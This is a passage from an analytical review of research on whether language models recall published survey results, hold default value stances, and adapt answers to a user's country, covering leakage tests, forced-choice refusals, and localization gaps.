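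The five tasks all concern wording and scoring rules. None requires a model to state what share of any public chose an answer, so a model could pass them all without having memorized any aggregate survey results.

### Results that count against recall

One way to look for leakage is to compare old surveys with new ones. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison as a check within a larger study of personas. Six open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered as individual respondents from four surveys. The two older surveys were the American and German parts of Wave 7, released in July 2020. The two newer ones were the American General Social Survey of 2024, released in May 2025, and its German counterpart of 2023, released in January 2025.

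The three Llama models have a training cutoff of December 2023, so they can't have seen either of the newer datasets. Performance was comparable on the old and new surveys. The researchers also note that the World Values Survey files are spread across formats that a developer collecting text would have little reason to include. They conclude that leakage into these models is highly unlikely.

For the Llama models, the comparison is evidence against any large benefit from having seen the data. The Qwen models are a weaker test because their training cutoffs are unknown and, by the paper's dates, the German survey came out about three and a half months before they did. The surveys also ask different questions. Fröhling and colleagues took 20 from each, half with very little disagreement among respondents and half with a lot. The General Social Survey set includes military service and hours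 of television, while the German World Values Survey set includes whether stealing is justifiable. If the World Values Survey questions were harder to predict, equal performance could hide an advantage from leakage.

A bigger problem is that remembered percentages would have been of little use, because each prompt called for one respondent's most likely answer. The entropy reported in the paper suggests that Germans split about 54 to 46 on generalized trust. Even a model that had memorized the exact split would give the more common answer each time, unless the respondent's profile suggested otherwise. The argument about file formats has a similar gap, because it covers only the raw data, and percentages also appear in reports, articles and news stories. The General Social Survey has included some of the target questions for decades, including those on divorce law and same-sex relations, so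 only the 2024 figures are certain to be new to the models.

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested four models on a quantity that people rarely quote. The models estimated what people in 125 countries believe about how many of their compatriots would give 1% of their household income to fight climate change. The true figures come from a Gallup survey of 2021 and 2022. The results appeared in a paper in February 2024 and on a website that April, but the national figures are available only in a chart and an interactive display, so they may not have been in the training data of a model trained mainly on text.

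Given only the country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku missed by 7.6 percentage points on average, Llama 4 Maverick by 8.1, GPT-4o mini by 9.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13.0. The paper lists GPT-4o mini's cutoff as October 2023, before the results were public, and later cutoffs for the other three. GPT-4o mini still did nearly as well as Claude and much better than Gemini, which has the latest cutoff. Four models are thin evidence, but possible exposure to the published results made no visible difference to accuracy.

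It is less clear that the predictions from country names were good enough to need an explanation. A regression on national statistics explained 59% of the variation between countries and missed by 4.8 points on countries it hadn't seen. If the errors are roughly normal, someone who guessed the world average for every country would miss by about

4.8 / √(1 − 0.59) ≈ 7.5 points

By this rough estimate, repeating one well-chosen number 125 times would do at least as well as Claude's 7.6. Powdthavee and Geiger call this condition evidence of "meaningful predictive capacity", but it may not be. The result does count against exact recall, because a model that remembered the chart would have done far better.

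Claude's and Llama's prediction errors both fell to 5.4 points when the prompt stated how many people in the country were themselves willing to pay. Removing this figure from the full prompt, which also gave data on income, education, religion and temperature, raised Claude's error by 1.5 points and Llama's by 2.2. When the researchers paired rich countries' data with poor countries' names and vice versa, the errors changed by less than one point.

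The swap rules out one mechanism, in which the model ignores the other data in the prompt and recalls a value associated with the country's name. But when the prompt includes a closely related survey result, the model can adjust that number downwards without recalling anything. Recall would matter most when the prompt contains only a country's name, and the swap can't be used there because there are no other data to mismatch with the name.

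Another manipulation fits the researchers' account less well. They reversed the willingness figures, so that countries where most people were willing to pay appeared in the prompt with 15%. Errors rose by only 0.8 to 5.3 points, and for Claude the rise wasn't statistically significant. If the errors are measured against the real survey answers, a model that reasoned mainly from the stated figure should have made much larger errors.

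Powdthavee and Geiger also argue that pure recall would produce uniform errors across countries, whereas the models' errors were smaller for richer and better-connected ones. But recall needn't be uniform. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that it was stronger for prominent companies than for obscure ones, and text about survey results presumably favours prominent countries similarly. Powdthavee and Geiger also told the models not to rely on memorised statistics, but that kind of instruction failed with GDP. They acknowledge that they can't fully rule out retrieval.

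*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested whether models had memorised the wording of a questionnaire. The study gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and had them fill in 68 items on attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. The human data came from 263 people who took part in research for a master's thesis in 2020. No model reproduced more than 4.7% of the items word for word, and how much a model reproduced was unrelated to how closely its simulated data resembled the human data.

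This rules out memorisation of the questionnaire as the reason models did well here, though their success was limited. The best model scored 0.81 for similarity to the human data, while a purely statistical model fitted to other respondents' answers scored 0.82, and the same people's real answers scored 0.89.

The low recall is consistent with the high recall that Han and colleagues found for GPT-5. They tested famous English questionnaires, whereas the Lithuanian version of at least one of these instruments was made for the thesis. The World Values Survey is probably closer to the famous questionnaires, since its questions have been online for years in dozens of languages. A model can also memorize a result without being able to quote the question, just as a person may remember that most Egyptians agreed with something about women and business but forget the wording.

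In the audit, the simulated data showed a significant indirect effect of one variable on another on four of seven paths where the human data showed none. Remembering this sample would not explain those effects. They suggest instead that the model had learned theories of organisational psychology, which link attitudes, engagement and performance.

### Tests that could separate the sources

A model's training data can't include the results of a survey fielded after its knowledge cutoff, but it may include earlier results. If 60% of a country agreed in the last wave and 62% agree now, a model can come within two points by repeating the old figure. Its predictions should therefore be compared with a baseline that carries the last published figure forward, and the most informative questions are those on which opinion has moved. If agreement has dropped to 45%, a prediction of 60% probably comes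 from the earlier results, while a prediction of 47% reflects something the model has learned about the change. Wave 8 of the World Values Survey would provide both questions on which opinion has moved and questions on which it has stayed stable, once its data are out.

The comparison also needs enough questions to detect an effect of recall. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 6 points and recall reduces its average error by 2 points. With 20 questions from before the cutoff and 20 from after it, the standard error of the difference is 6 × √(2/20), or about 1.9 points, so the effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 200 of each, the standard error is 0.6 points, and the effect would be clear.

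Comparing models with different training cutoffs helps to separate leakage from the difficulty of the questions. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) had models simulate several years of a professional survey of cybersecurity staff, and included GPT-3.5, whose training data end in 2021, as a contrast to newer models. A similar test for the World Values Survey would compare an older and a newer model on Waves 7 and 8, choosing them so that only the newer one could have been trained on the Wave 8 results. If the newer model's lead is much larger on Wave 8 than on Wave 7, exposure to the results is the likely reason.

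Questions that no survey has asked before are a harder test, since there is no earlier figure to reuse. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, come closest to measuring how much harder. They trained a prediction system on the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021, using a language model only to turn the text of each question into numbers. The system was good at *retrodiction*, or estimating opinion in years when the survey had skipped a question, and its estimates matched other organisations' polls from such years. It performed only modestly on questions with no survey answers in its training data.

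This is a trained system, so its results don't transfer directly to a chatbot, but the contrast is useful because the researchers controlled which survey answers it was trained on. Knowing how people answered the same question in another year evidently accounts for much of its accuracy. The control isn't perfect, since Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that memorised economic data leave traces even in the numerical representations of text that such systems use. Any such leak would have helped with the new questions, though, and the system still had trouble with them.

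Rewording published questions is cheaper, but most rewording doesn't test whether a model is recalling the results. AlKhamissi and colleagues had ChatGPT write four variants of each World Values Survey item, such as "To what extent do you trust private banks?" These variants show whether a model's answers depend on the exact phrasing, and they would hinder a model that needs the original sentence to recognise the item. But the published percentage is still roughly the right answer to the reworded question, so a model that remembers it and recognises the item can still use it.

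A stricter version of the test would change the question enough to change the correct answer. A researcher could ask a model what percentage of Egyptians agree that *women* make better business executives than men do, ask a sample of Egyptians whether they agree, and see whether the model repeats the percentage from the original survey question. Such tests are presumably rare because they require new interviews.

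The simplest test, which needs no new data, is to ask the model for the published figure itself, such as the percentage of Egyptian respondents in Wave 7 who agreed with the statement about executives. Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend asking directly because it requires only the name of a variable and a date.

Frequent exact matches are strong evidence that a model has seen the published figures. Suppose a model that doesn't remember the figures can estimate each one to within five points either way, with every whole number in that range equally likely. It would match the published number one time in 11 on average, or about twice in 20 questions. The probability of 12 or more matches in 20 would be less than one in ten million, so a model that scored 12 would almost certainly have seen the figures. This test would miss vague memories, such as "around two thirds", which a model that scored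 two might still have.

No study seems to have systematically asked models directly for World Values Survey percentages, and none of the studies above tested a chatbot on Wave 8 results or on new questions alongside old ones from the survey. *It Knew Too Much* comes closest, with one question on which the models gave recalled information without being asked for it. For the other questions, it is unknown how much of a model's simulation accuracy comes from recall.

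### When recall is enough

When the task is only to describe a population's views, recall is legitimate knowledge. A model that has memorised the survey table can correctly report what Egyptians said about women in business in 2018. But a user could also look up the table, so the model is mainly useful for questions that nobody has asked yet, and its score on published questions may be a poor guide to how well it answers those. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) accepts that models' answers have matched people's in a variety of experiments, but argues that models can't simulate people in novel scenarios too far from their training data. *It Knew Too Much* similarly concludes that reproducing known survey results is no evidence of being able to predict new ones.

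Remembered figures also become outdated. A model that reproduced every Egyptian percentage from 2018 would get a perfect score on a Wave 7 benchmark in 2026, even if Egyptian opinion had since changed. A model that inferred its answers could in principle account for more recent events, but it would lose points wherever its answers then differed from the 2018 figures.

Neither recalling survey results nor inferring a population's views is evidence that a model holds those views, but recall can interfere with attempts to measure the model's default stance. If the models in *It Knew Too Much* answered in the language of each community, as the comparison suggests, then a more trusting answer in one language may partly reflect the model's own stance and partly its recall of how trusting that language's speakers are. Han and colleagues similarly worry that a contaminated model may reproduce the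 profile expected from the scientific literature.

Törnberg and Schimmel found that models usually assume a researcher or pollster is asking, so they may treat a plain question about trust as a request for the research findings. They would be less likely to do so if the same issue came up in an everyday form, such as a user wondering whether to lend a new neighbour a spare key.

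## What a model answers when no country is named

Asking a model a survey question without naming a country is simpler than asking it to predict a country's answer, but it may not reveal a default stance, because survey questions assume a respondent who lives a human life. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 survey items to ten models in 11 languages. When they asked GPT-4 how important leisure time was in its life, it sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining the latter with "As an artificial intelligence, I don't require leisure time, so my answer is 4". An even mix of the two replies averages to the middle of the scale, an answer GPT-4 didn't give. The paper's 2025 preprint reports similar patterns in the other nine models.

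### Four ways to ask

Most researchers force a choice among the survey's options, which rules out replies that the model might otherwise have given, such as "it depends".

Repeated sampling shows whether a model's choice is steady. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté ran each prompt 12 times, varying the randomness settings and whether the model was given a general instruction to be helpful. On average, 87% of the replies matched the most common one. A single run therefore usually shows how these models respond to one exact prompt, but even perfect agreement between runs doesn't show that they would respond the same way to other wordings.

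A researcher can also let the model write freely and have a person or a second model assign the text to one of the survey's options. The model can then hedge, so someone has to decide whether, for example, a list of pros and cons that ends with a mild recommendation counts as "agree".

The last method gives the model a practical decision instead of asking about values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) took 100 job application cover letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions, had GPT-4o rewrite every letter in two opposite tones (individualist and collectivist, for example) and asked five models which version they preferred. This is closer to what people use models for, but the reason for a choice is harder to identify. A model that prefers the individualist letter may favour individualism, expect employers to favour it, or judge that version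 better written.

### Refusals and "it depends"

The most detailed evidence on forced choice comes from *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), though it concerns models that are now obsolete. The paper studies the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose between two degrees of agreement and two of disagreement, with no neutral option. The test places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option.

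Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out. They showed ten models each statement with its four options and asked for an opinion. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth picked one only once. The three Llama 2 models picked one for between 6.5% and 45.2% of the statements. An early version of Mistral 7B picked one most often, but still didn't for about a quarter of the statements.

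The researchers then read 100 of the replies that didn't count as answers. The model refused to discuss the subject in only 6% of them, argued both sides in 63%, and argued for one side in 22%. It also stressed in 95% of the replies that it couldn't express an opinion, so in at least 17 of the 100 it must have done this while arguing for one side. A researcher who counts only clear choices as answers would miss the stance in those replies.

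Pressure got only some models to give valid answers. Röttger and colleagues tried four forcing instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 gave almost no valid answers. GPT-3.5 gave at least 80.6%, while the Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying once the prompt included threats. A ranking of models by their forced answers therefore compares the views of only the models that complied.

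Dropping the unusable replies has a cost that one can calculate. Suppose a share *v* of a model's replies is usable, and a share *s* of those say "agree". If the researcher knows nothing about which side the model would have taken in the rest, its overall share of agreement could be anywhere between

*vs* and *vs* + (1 − *v*)

If a model picks an option in 30% of runs and agrees in 80% of those, a paper that drops the other runs will report 80% agreement. Agreement across all runs could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, depending on how the dropped runs are counted. More runs do not narrow this range, because its width is the share of runs dropped. Forcing a choice produces a single number, but it describes the model's answers when it can't abstain. The most informative report for this model would be 24% "agree", 6% "disagree" and 70% no choice.

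Refusals are also far from random and depend on both the question and the language. In the ten-model study, the item on how proud respondents were to be citizens of their country had the fewest usable replies, followed by the item on whether abortion is justifiable. When the prompt asked for the perspective of a human, GPT-3.5 gave a usable reply to every item in Hindi but to only 38% in Russian. GPT-4 gave usable replies to 92% of items in Japanese and 36% in Farsi. Anyone who drops the refusals and compares GPT-3.5's Hindi and Russian answers is partly comparing answers to different questions.

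Adding a neutral option can change the result completely. Mazeika and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between two outcomes and concluded that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o every pairing of the same 11 countries, in both orders. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose "No preference" every time.

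Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the format largely creates such preferences. They are right that the unequal ranking does not describe how GPT-4o answers when it can abstain, but the neutral answer doesn't prove that the model has no leaning. GPT-4o had two stable responses, one for each format, and a full description of its default would include both.

### Open answers

*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) compared four answer formats on the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire. Five models chose from the listed options, chose from the same options in reverse order, gave a "clear stance" in their own words, or answered freely. GPT-4o then matched the written replies to survey options. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these replies by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's matches about 96% of the time.

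Every prompt asked the model to answer as a married, middle-class, well-educated man under 50 from Bangladesh, Germany or the United States. The experiment therefore shows how the format affects a model's predictions for a persona from a named country, and the effect on its default stance may be different. The persona probably also explains why so few of the free replies were unclassifiable (at most 7%, and none for Bangladesh).

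Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match a culture better when they can answer freely. Their results for the ten World Values Survey questions only weakly support this. The table averages their scores for English prompts over the five models and three countries.

| Format | Exact matches with the survey answer | Score with partial credit for near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Listed options | 43% | 67% |
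| Listed options, reversed | 35% | 66% |
| Own words, clear stance required | 37% | 69% |
| Own words, no constraint | 40% | 70% |

Free answers score about three points higher if near misses count and about three points lower if they don't. With ten questions per country, one different answer changes a model's exact-match score by ten points, so neither difference means much. The scores for Bengali prompts don't help, because for all five models the scores for the last three formats are the same as the English scores for the first three, which looks like a copying error.

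The effect of option order on individual models is harder to dismiss. Answering as a Bangladeshi man, GPT-4o matched the survey on eight of the ten questions with the options in their original order and on four with the order reversed. Reversing the options changed several of its answers even though the persona specified whose views to give.

### The pull towards four countries

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté ran the broadest test of how much of a model's default persists under prompts meant to change it. They used all 24 items of Hofstede's Values Survey Module and 39 from the World Values Survey, and had native speakers correct the translations. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they collected 332,640 replies from ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen and Mistral Large.

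The researchers used four kinds of prompt. The first was the plain question in the local language. The second, also in the local language, asked the model to reply "from the perspective of a human". The other two asked for the perspective of, say, a Brazilian person, either in the local language or in English. The models kept switching between answering as a human and as a machine when given the plain question, so the researchers used those replies only to count refusals. Their baseline is the "human" prompt, and the answers to it fall somewhere between a default stance and a prediction about people in general.

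To compare models with publics, they correlated the models' average answers with each country's average answers across 23 World Values Survey questions. The table shows the results, averaged over the ten models. The last two columns concern the same answers, those the models gave when an English prompt asked for the perspective of a person from the country in that row. (For Egypt, the prompt asked for an Arab person.)

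| Country | "Human" prompt in all 11 languages: correlation with this country | Persona from this country: correlation with this country | Persona from this country: correlation with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Egypt | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Turkey | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Iran | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| China | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Russia | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
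| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Japan | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Netherlands | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| United States | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Germany | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

With the "human" prompt, the models' answers resembled those of Germans, Americans, Dutch and Japanese people far more than anyone else's. Naming a country always moved the answers towards that country's, but for seven of the ten other countries they were still closer to American opinion. When the models played an Indian, their answers had a correlation of 0.20 with Indians' answers and 0.72 with Americans'.

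Egypt is the exception. The Arab persona moved the models further from their usual answers than any other persona did, but they overshot, and the persona's answers correlated more strongly with Iranian opinion (0.67) than with Egyptian opinion (0.48). The answers may have reflected a general idea of a conservative Muslim country, with little detail specific to Egypt. Part of the difference may come from missing data, because interviewers in Egypt did not ask about homosexuality, prostitution, casual sex or sex before marriage.

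People in the four favoured countries also give similar answers to these 23 questions, so the pull is probably better described as towards prosperous, secular societies than towards Japan in particular.

The models also do not simply reproduce the opinions of these four publics. When asked to choose between protecting the environment and economic growth, they put the environment first in 98% of replies, while more than half of the respondents in the United States and Japan chose the economy. The researchers left this item out of the correlations because the answers varied too little, so the comparison omits the models' most uniform stance.

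On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), the models rated homosexuality 8.7 on average over all countries and the three remaining prompts. The ten national publics that answered the question averaged 4.6. For Brazil, the models averaged 9.9 and Brazilians averaged 5.0. Across the ten ethical questions, the gap between the most and least permissive country was generally two to four times as large in the survey as in the models' answers.

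The pattern hardly depended on where a model came from. DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, had the same top four as the American models. Although the paper appeared in a journal in July 2026, all ten models it tested are now at least a generation old.

### Is there a default at all?

Röttger, Khan and their respective colleagues doubt that results like these describe a property of the model. In 2024 Röttger's group tested two models that would choose an answer, varying only the question before each statement, such as "What is your opinion on" or "What is your view on". GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis with one wording, but −3.2 and −4.4 with another, which is further left and more libertarian. The gap between wordings was larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral"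 when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when it asked for its "view".

Khan and colleagues got similar results from newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They selected 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the order of the options and whether the model replied with a number or with the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of these changes was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. Their formula multiplies each condition's average by its share of the sample before subtracting. With two conditions of equal size, this halves the difference, so if they applied the formula as written, the real shifts were twice as large as reported.

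Their cover-letter experiment was also unstable, but not uniformly. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales had effects of at most 0.09. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.02 on the preference about power distance. Telling the model it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed some preferences considerably. Khan and colleagues treat these roles as interchangeable, which is debatable, since a coach and an employer may look for different things in a letter.

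Other evidence suggests that models' answers are fairly consistent. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite a 2024 study by Moore, Deshpande and Yang, who found larger models relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations and uses, though less so on controversial topics. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on Rozado's finding that models lean in the same political direction on many different tests. Ten models from three continents would also be unlikely to match the same four countries most closely if their answers were mostly noise. A shared tendency, such as avoiding the ends of a scale, could contribute to the resemblance, but it wouldn't by itself make the answers rise and fall with German opinion from one question to the next.

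The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In Röttger's own data, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings. GPT-3.5's answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral's on 14, so they stayed on one side for the other 39 and 48. If each answer were a coin flip between the two, the answers would stay on one side through all ten wordings for about one statement in 500 (2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.002). "Spinning arrow" fairly describes some answers and the exact position on the compass, but it describes the general direction poorly.

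A model can also answer consistently across paraphrases because it tends to agree with any statement it is given. Röttger and colleagues mention an earlier test in which researchers negated the statements, and GPT-3.5 still came out left-libertarian but substantially more centrist. Some of its apparent leaning evidently came from a tendency to agree.

Some claims need more stable answers than others. When asked whether abortion is justifiable, again on a scale from 1 to 10, the models in the ten-model study averaged 5.59, Germans 5.46, Americans 5.07 and Turks 2.57. The halfway point between Germany and Turkey is about 4.0, so the models' average would have to fall by 1.6 points before it was closer to Turkish opinion than to German. The halfway point between Germany and the United States is about 5.3, so a fall of a third of a point would bring the average closer to American opinion. An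 effect of 0.114 on Khan's scale corresponds to about one point here. A format effect of that size is too small to change the first comparison but could reverse the second, so the second could not be relied on.

To say that a model holds a view on abortion, one would need at least the following from its answers:

- They stay on the same side across paraphrases, and switch from "agree" to "disagree" when the statement is negated.
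- Reversing the options or changing the scale moves them by less than the distance on which the claim depends.
- They agree across languages. If they don't, the claim has to name the language, as in "holds this view in Arabic".
- The model takes the same side when it may abstain, at least in those runs where it does choose.

No study described here applied all four tests to the same questions. The preference for the environment over growth comes closest to passing all four. It was nearly unanimous across ten models, 11 languages and three kinds of prompt, but Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used only one wording and one order of the options. GPT-3.5's view on sex outside marriage fails the first test. None of these stability experiments included a model released in 2026, and newer models could well give steadier answers. This would be easy to check, since repeating Röttger's ten wordings takes 620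 prompts per model.

### When neutrality is a policy

A company whose chatbot serves people on both sides of the abortion debate has a reason to keep it from taking sides. During training, the company can reward replies that decline to give an opinion or that set out both positions, and penalise those that pick one. The model will then answer neutrally because it was trained to. Such an answer is part of the default stance, since it is what users get when they ask, but it is weak evidence of how the model would summarise an abortion debate or choose which of two articles to recommend.

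Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that average answers fell near the middle of the scale on 23 of their 63 items, including items on abortion, divorce and euthanasia. They suspect that the models were deliberately calibrated to give inoffensive replies. The answers alone can't confirm this, because models may also end up in the middle if the texts they learned from are divided. On abortion, however, the models combined a middling average with many refusals. This points towards deliberate calibration, because divided texts would not by themselves teach a model to say that it has no opinions.

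The middle of a scale is also closer to some countries' views than to others'. The models' 5.59 on abortion is almost exactly the midpoint of 5.5, yet it is more permissive than the average answer in every one of the 11 countries except the Netherlands. It is closest to the German average, so a model that simply stayed in the middle would look German on this item.

Someone also has to decide which questions count as contested. Most of the models treated abortion as an open question and the acceptability of homosexuality as nearly settled, although national averages vary more for homosexuality, from 1.6 in Iran to 9.0 in the Netherlands, than for abortion. This distinction is a value judgement, whether it came from developers' instructions, the people who rated replies during training or the training texts, and an Iranian or Russian user would notice it quickly.

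A trained neutral answer and a real absence of leaning look the same in a survey. GPT-4o's "No preference" between lives in different countries could have been either, and its unequal ranking appeared only on the scale without a midpoint. Many ordinary tasks have no midpoint either, such as choosing the best three of 40 applicants for a recruiter.

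## Whether knowledge of a country's views changes how a model acts

Suppose the recruiter with 40 applicants works for a company in Cairo. A model may be able to state what share of Egyptians think men make better business executives than women do, and still rank the applicants exactly as it would for a company in Toronto. Or the Egyptian figure may influence its ranking, which many people would consider worse. Survey questions can't show which happens, because they are about the view itself. The evidence has to come from tasks where the user wants something else and the country is only part of the background. So far, most of this evidence concerns topics far less contentious than hiring.

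### Celsius, Fahrenheit and the user's country

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests whether models choose units of measurement that the user is likely to understand. Its dataset, CAPRI, has 4,992 short conversations about pictures. One is about a thermometer that shows both Fahrenheit and Celsius. The user asks for help with it, gives a name and a phone number, and then asks what the temperature is. The answer should be in Celsius if the user is called Antoine and the number has the French format, and in Fahrenheit if the user is called James and the number is American.

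The researchers adapted the conversations to ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They also varied how much each conversation revealed:

1. only the final question
2. a conversation with neutral phrases in place of the clues
3. one clue, followed at once by the question
4. two clues, followed at once by the question
5. the whole conversation, with both clues
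6. the neutral conversation plus a statement such as "I am from France"

In separate tasks, each model named the user's country and answered the user's question in these conversations. The researchers scored only the unit of the answer, so a wrong temperature in Celsius still counted as correct for Antoine.

These figures cover the 3,672 conversations about temperature, distance, speed, room size and price. With no clues, the models almost never named the right country, and they used the right unit about 30 to 60% of the time. A single clue raised accuracy on the country to around 80%, while accuracy on the unit rose much more slowly. With two clues, the models identified the country almost perfectly but still often chose the wrong unit. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every model family except Llama.

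The two accuracy figures are hard to compare because many of the countries share the same units. A chatbot that ignored the user and always answered in metric units and dollars would be right about temperature for nine of the ten countries and about speed for eight. Britain is excluded for distance and room size because usage there is mixed, so the chatbot would be right for eight of the remaining nine countries. On prices it would be right only for Americans. Overall, it would be right in 2,730 of the 3,672 conversations, or 74%, without adapting to the user at all, whereas naming the same country every time would score about 10%. Prices are the best test, since each of the ten countries has its own currency. Without clues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave every price in dollars.

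Reasoning before answering closed much of the gap. Models that reasoned without any special guidance chose the right unit more often than models that answered immediately. When Miao and colleagues told models to work out the user's background before answering, the best ones chose the right unit at least as often as they named the right country. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models improved less. The larger models could already identify a French user and recall that the French use Celsius, so the step they had been missing was evidently connecting the two.

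However, even the basic prompt told models to suit the answer to the user's "preference and cultural background". CAPRI therefore measures how well models follow a general request to adapt, and they may well adapt less for ordinary users, who give no such instruction. People didn't follow the request perfectly either. When annotators who had lived in the relevant country played the chatbot, they chose the right unit in 91% of that country's conversations, but in only 75% of the American ones included as a check.

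Writing in the user's language made answers in dollars less common but did not eliminate them. In a small test with Korean, French and Portuguese conversations about prices, Qwen3-VL-32B could easily identify the country from the language. It still answered in dollars 29% of the time when it saw only the question, and 5% of the time when it saw the whole conversation, which contained clues to the country.

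These findings apply to values only by analogy. The researchers chose units because they are conventions with a correct answer for each country. Nearly every French user wants Celsius, but many people in a country may disagree with the majority opinion. Even when a user shares that opinion, it is no reason to give them different advice. For values too, however, knowing about a user's country and acting on that knowledge are separate abilities.

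CAPRI comes slightly closer to matters of judgement with questions about whether a scene shows "afternoon" or "evening", or whether a picture shows "few" or "some" of something. These have no correct answer, so CAPRI measures how often adding "I am from" and a country's name changed the model's choice. It did so in 2.6% of cases for Qwen3-VL-32B, 7.3% for Gemma 4 31B and 8.6% for Gemini. China was among the countries that changed Qwen's answers least, and CAPRI suggests this is a sign that Qwen, a Chinese model, leans towards China. But Israel had the same score as China, and the margin of error for a single country is about four points, so the data can't support that reading.

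### The explicit-implicit gap

When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers "orange", but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answers "green". Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) call this difference the *explicit-implicit localization gap* in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. It concerns whether a model applies local knowledge when only the language indicates the country. The knowledge-to-simulation gap instead compares two ways of obtaining a prediction about a named group.

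They wrote questions with two options, one American and one local, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". The languages were English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. For Turkish, the gap is

gap = P(local answer | "I live in Turkey" + the question in English) − P(local answer | the question in Turkish)

The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for most of the seven models, and it reached 68 points for Aya 8B in Bengali, although Aya's developers built it to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for Gemma 2 27B, and it was 37 for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B.

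The formula changes both the language and the country cue, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cue. Some of the gap also reflects questions that were too vague to answer. In an English question, "here" could mean Lagos or Sydney, and the models did much better on the American questions too once the prompt mentioned the United States. When the prompt gave no context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names, which is reasonable when a question asks what is common "here" without saying where that is.

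The gap also fell sharply for every model and language when the researchers replaced the full statement of the country with a single local word before the question, such as a dish, a currency or a city. This seems to conflict with CAPRI, where one clue was enough to identify the country but not to correct the unit. The tasks may explain the difference. In the two-option test, the model only has to recognise the local answer, whereas in CAPRI it has to produce the local unit itself. Advice is more like CAPRI, since the model has to come up with the culturally appropriate recommendation without a list of options.

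Naming the country also made open-ended writing more uniform. Each model wrote 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, with and without the user's country stated. The table gives the average similarity between the stories, where a higher number means less variety.

| Model | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 |
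| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 |

GPT-4o's difference is about the size of its standard error, so only the other four models clearly lost variety. Some loss is expected, because thirty stories set in Turkey have more in common than thirty stories that could be set anywhere. It is more worrying that the stories also became more stereotypical, although this was judged by a language model and not by readers from the countries concerned. If the judgement is right, a model that has learned "the user is Turkish" may write for an imagined typical Turk, much as persona prompts produced exaggerated national opinions.

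Veselovsky and colleagues then changed the model's internal calculations instead of the prompt. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, for questions with and without a statement like "I live in Turkey". They then added the average difference, called a *steering vector*, to the activations while the model answered questions that named no country. The table shows how often the model chose the local option, which random guessing would pick 50% of the time.

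| Type of question | No country stated | Steering vector added | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Questions written by OpenAI's o1-preview | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge | 75% | 77% | 86% |

The vector recovered part of the benefit of stating the country, and the stories stayed more varied and, according to the model judge, less stereotypical. A vector calculated only from questions about names also worked for other types of question. The local knowledge was therefore already in the model, in a fairly general form, but the plain question didn't bring it out. However, the benchmark mostly covers names, places and customs, and no result shows that the vector would change an answer about divorce or advice to someone considering one.

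### Which country a model assumes

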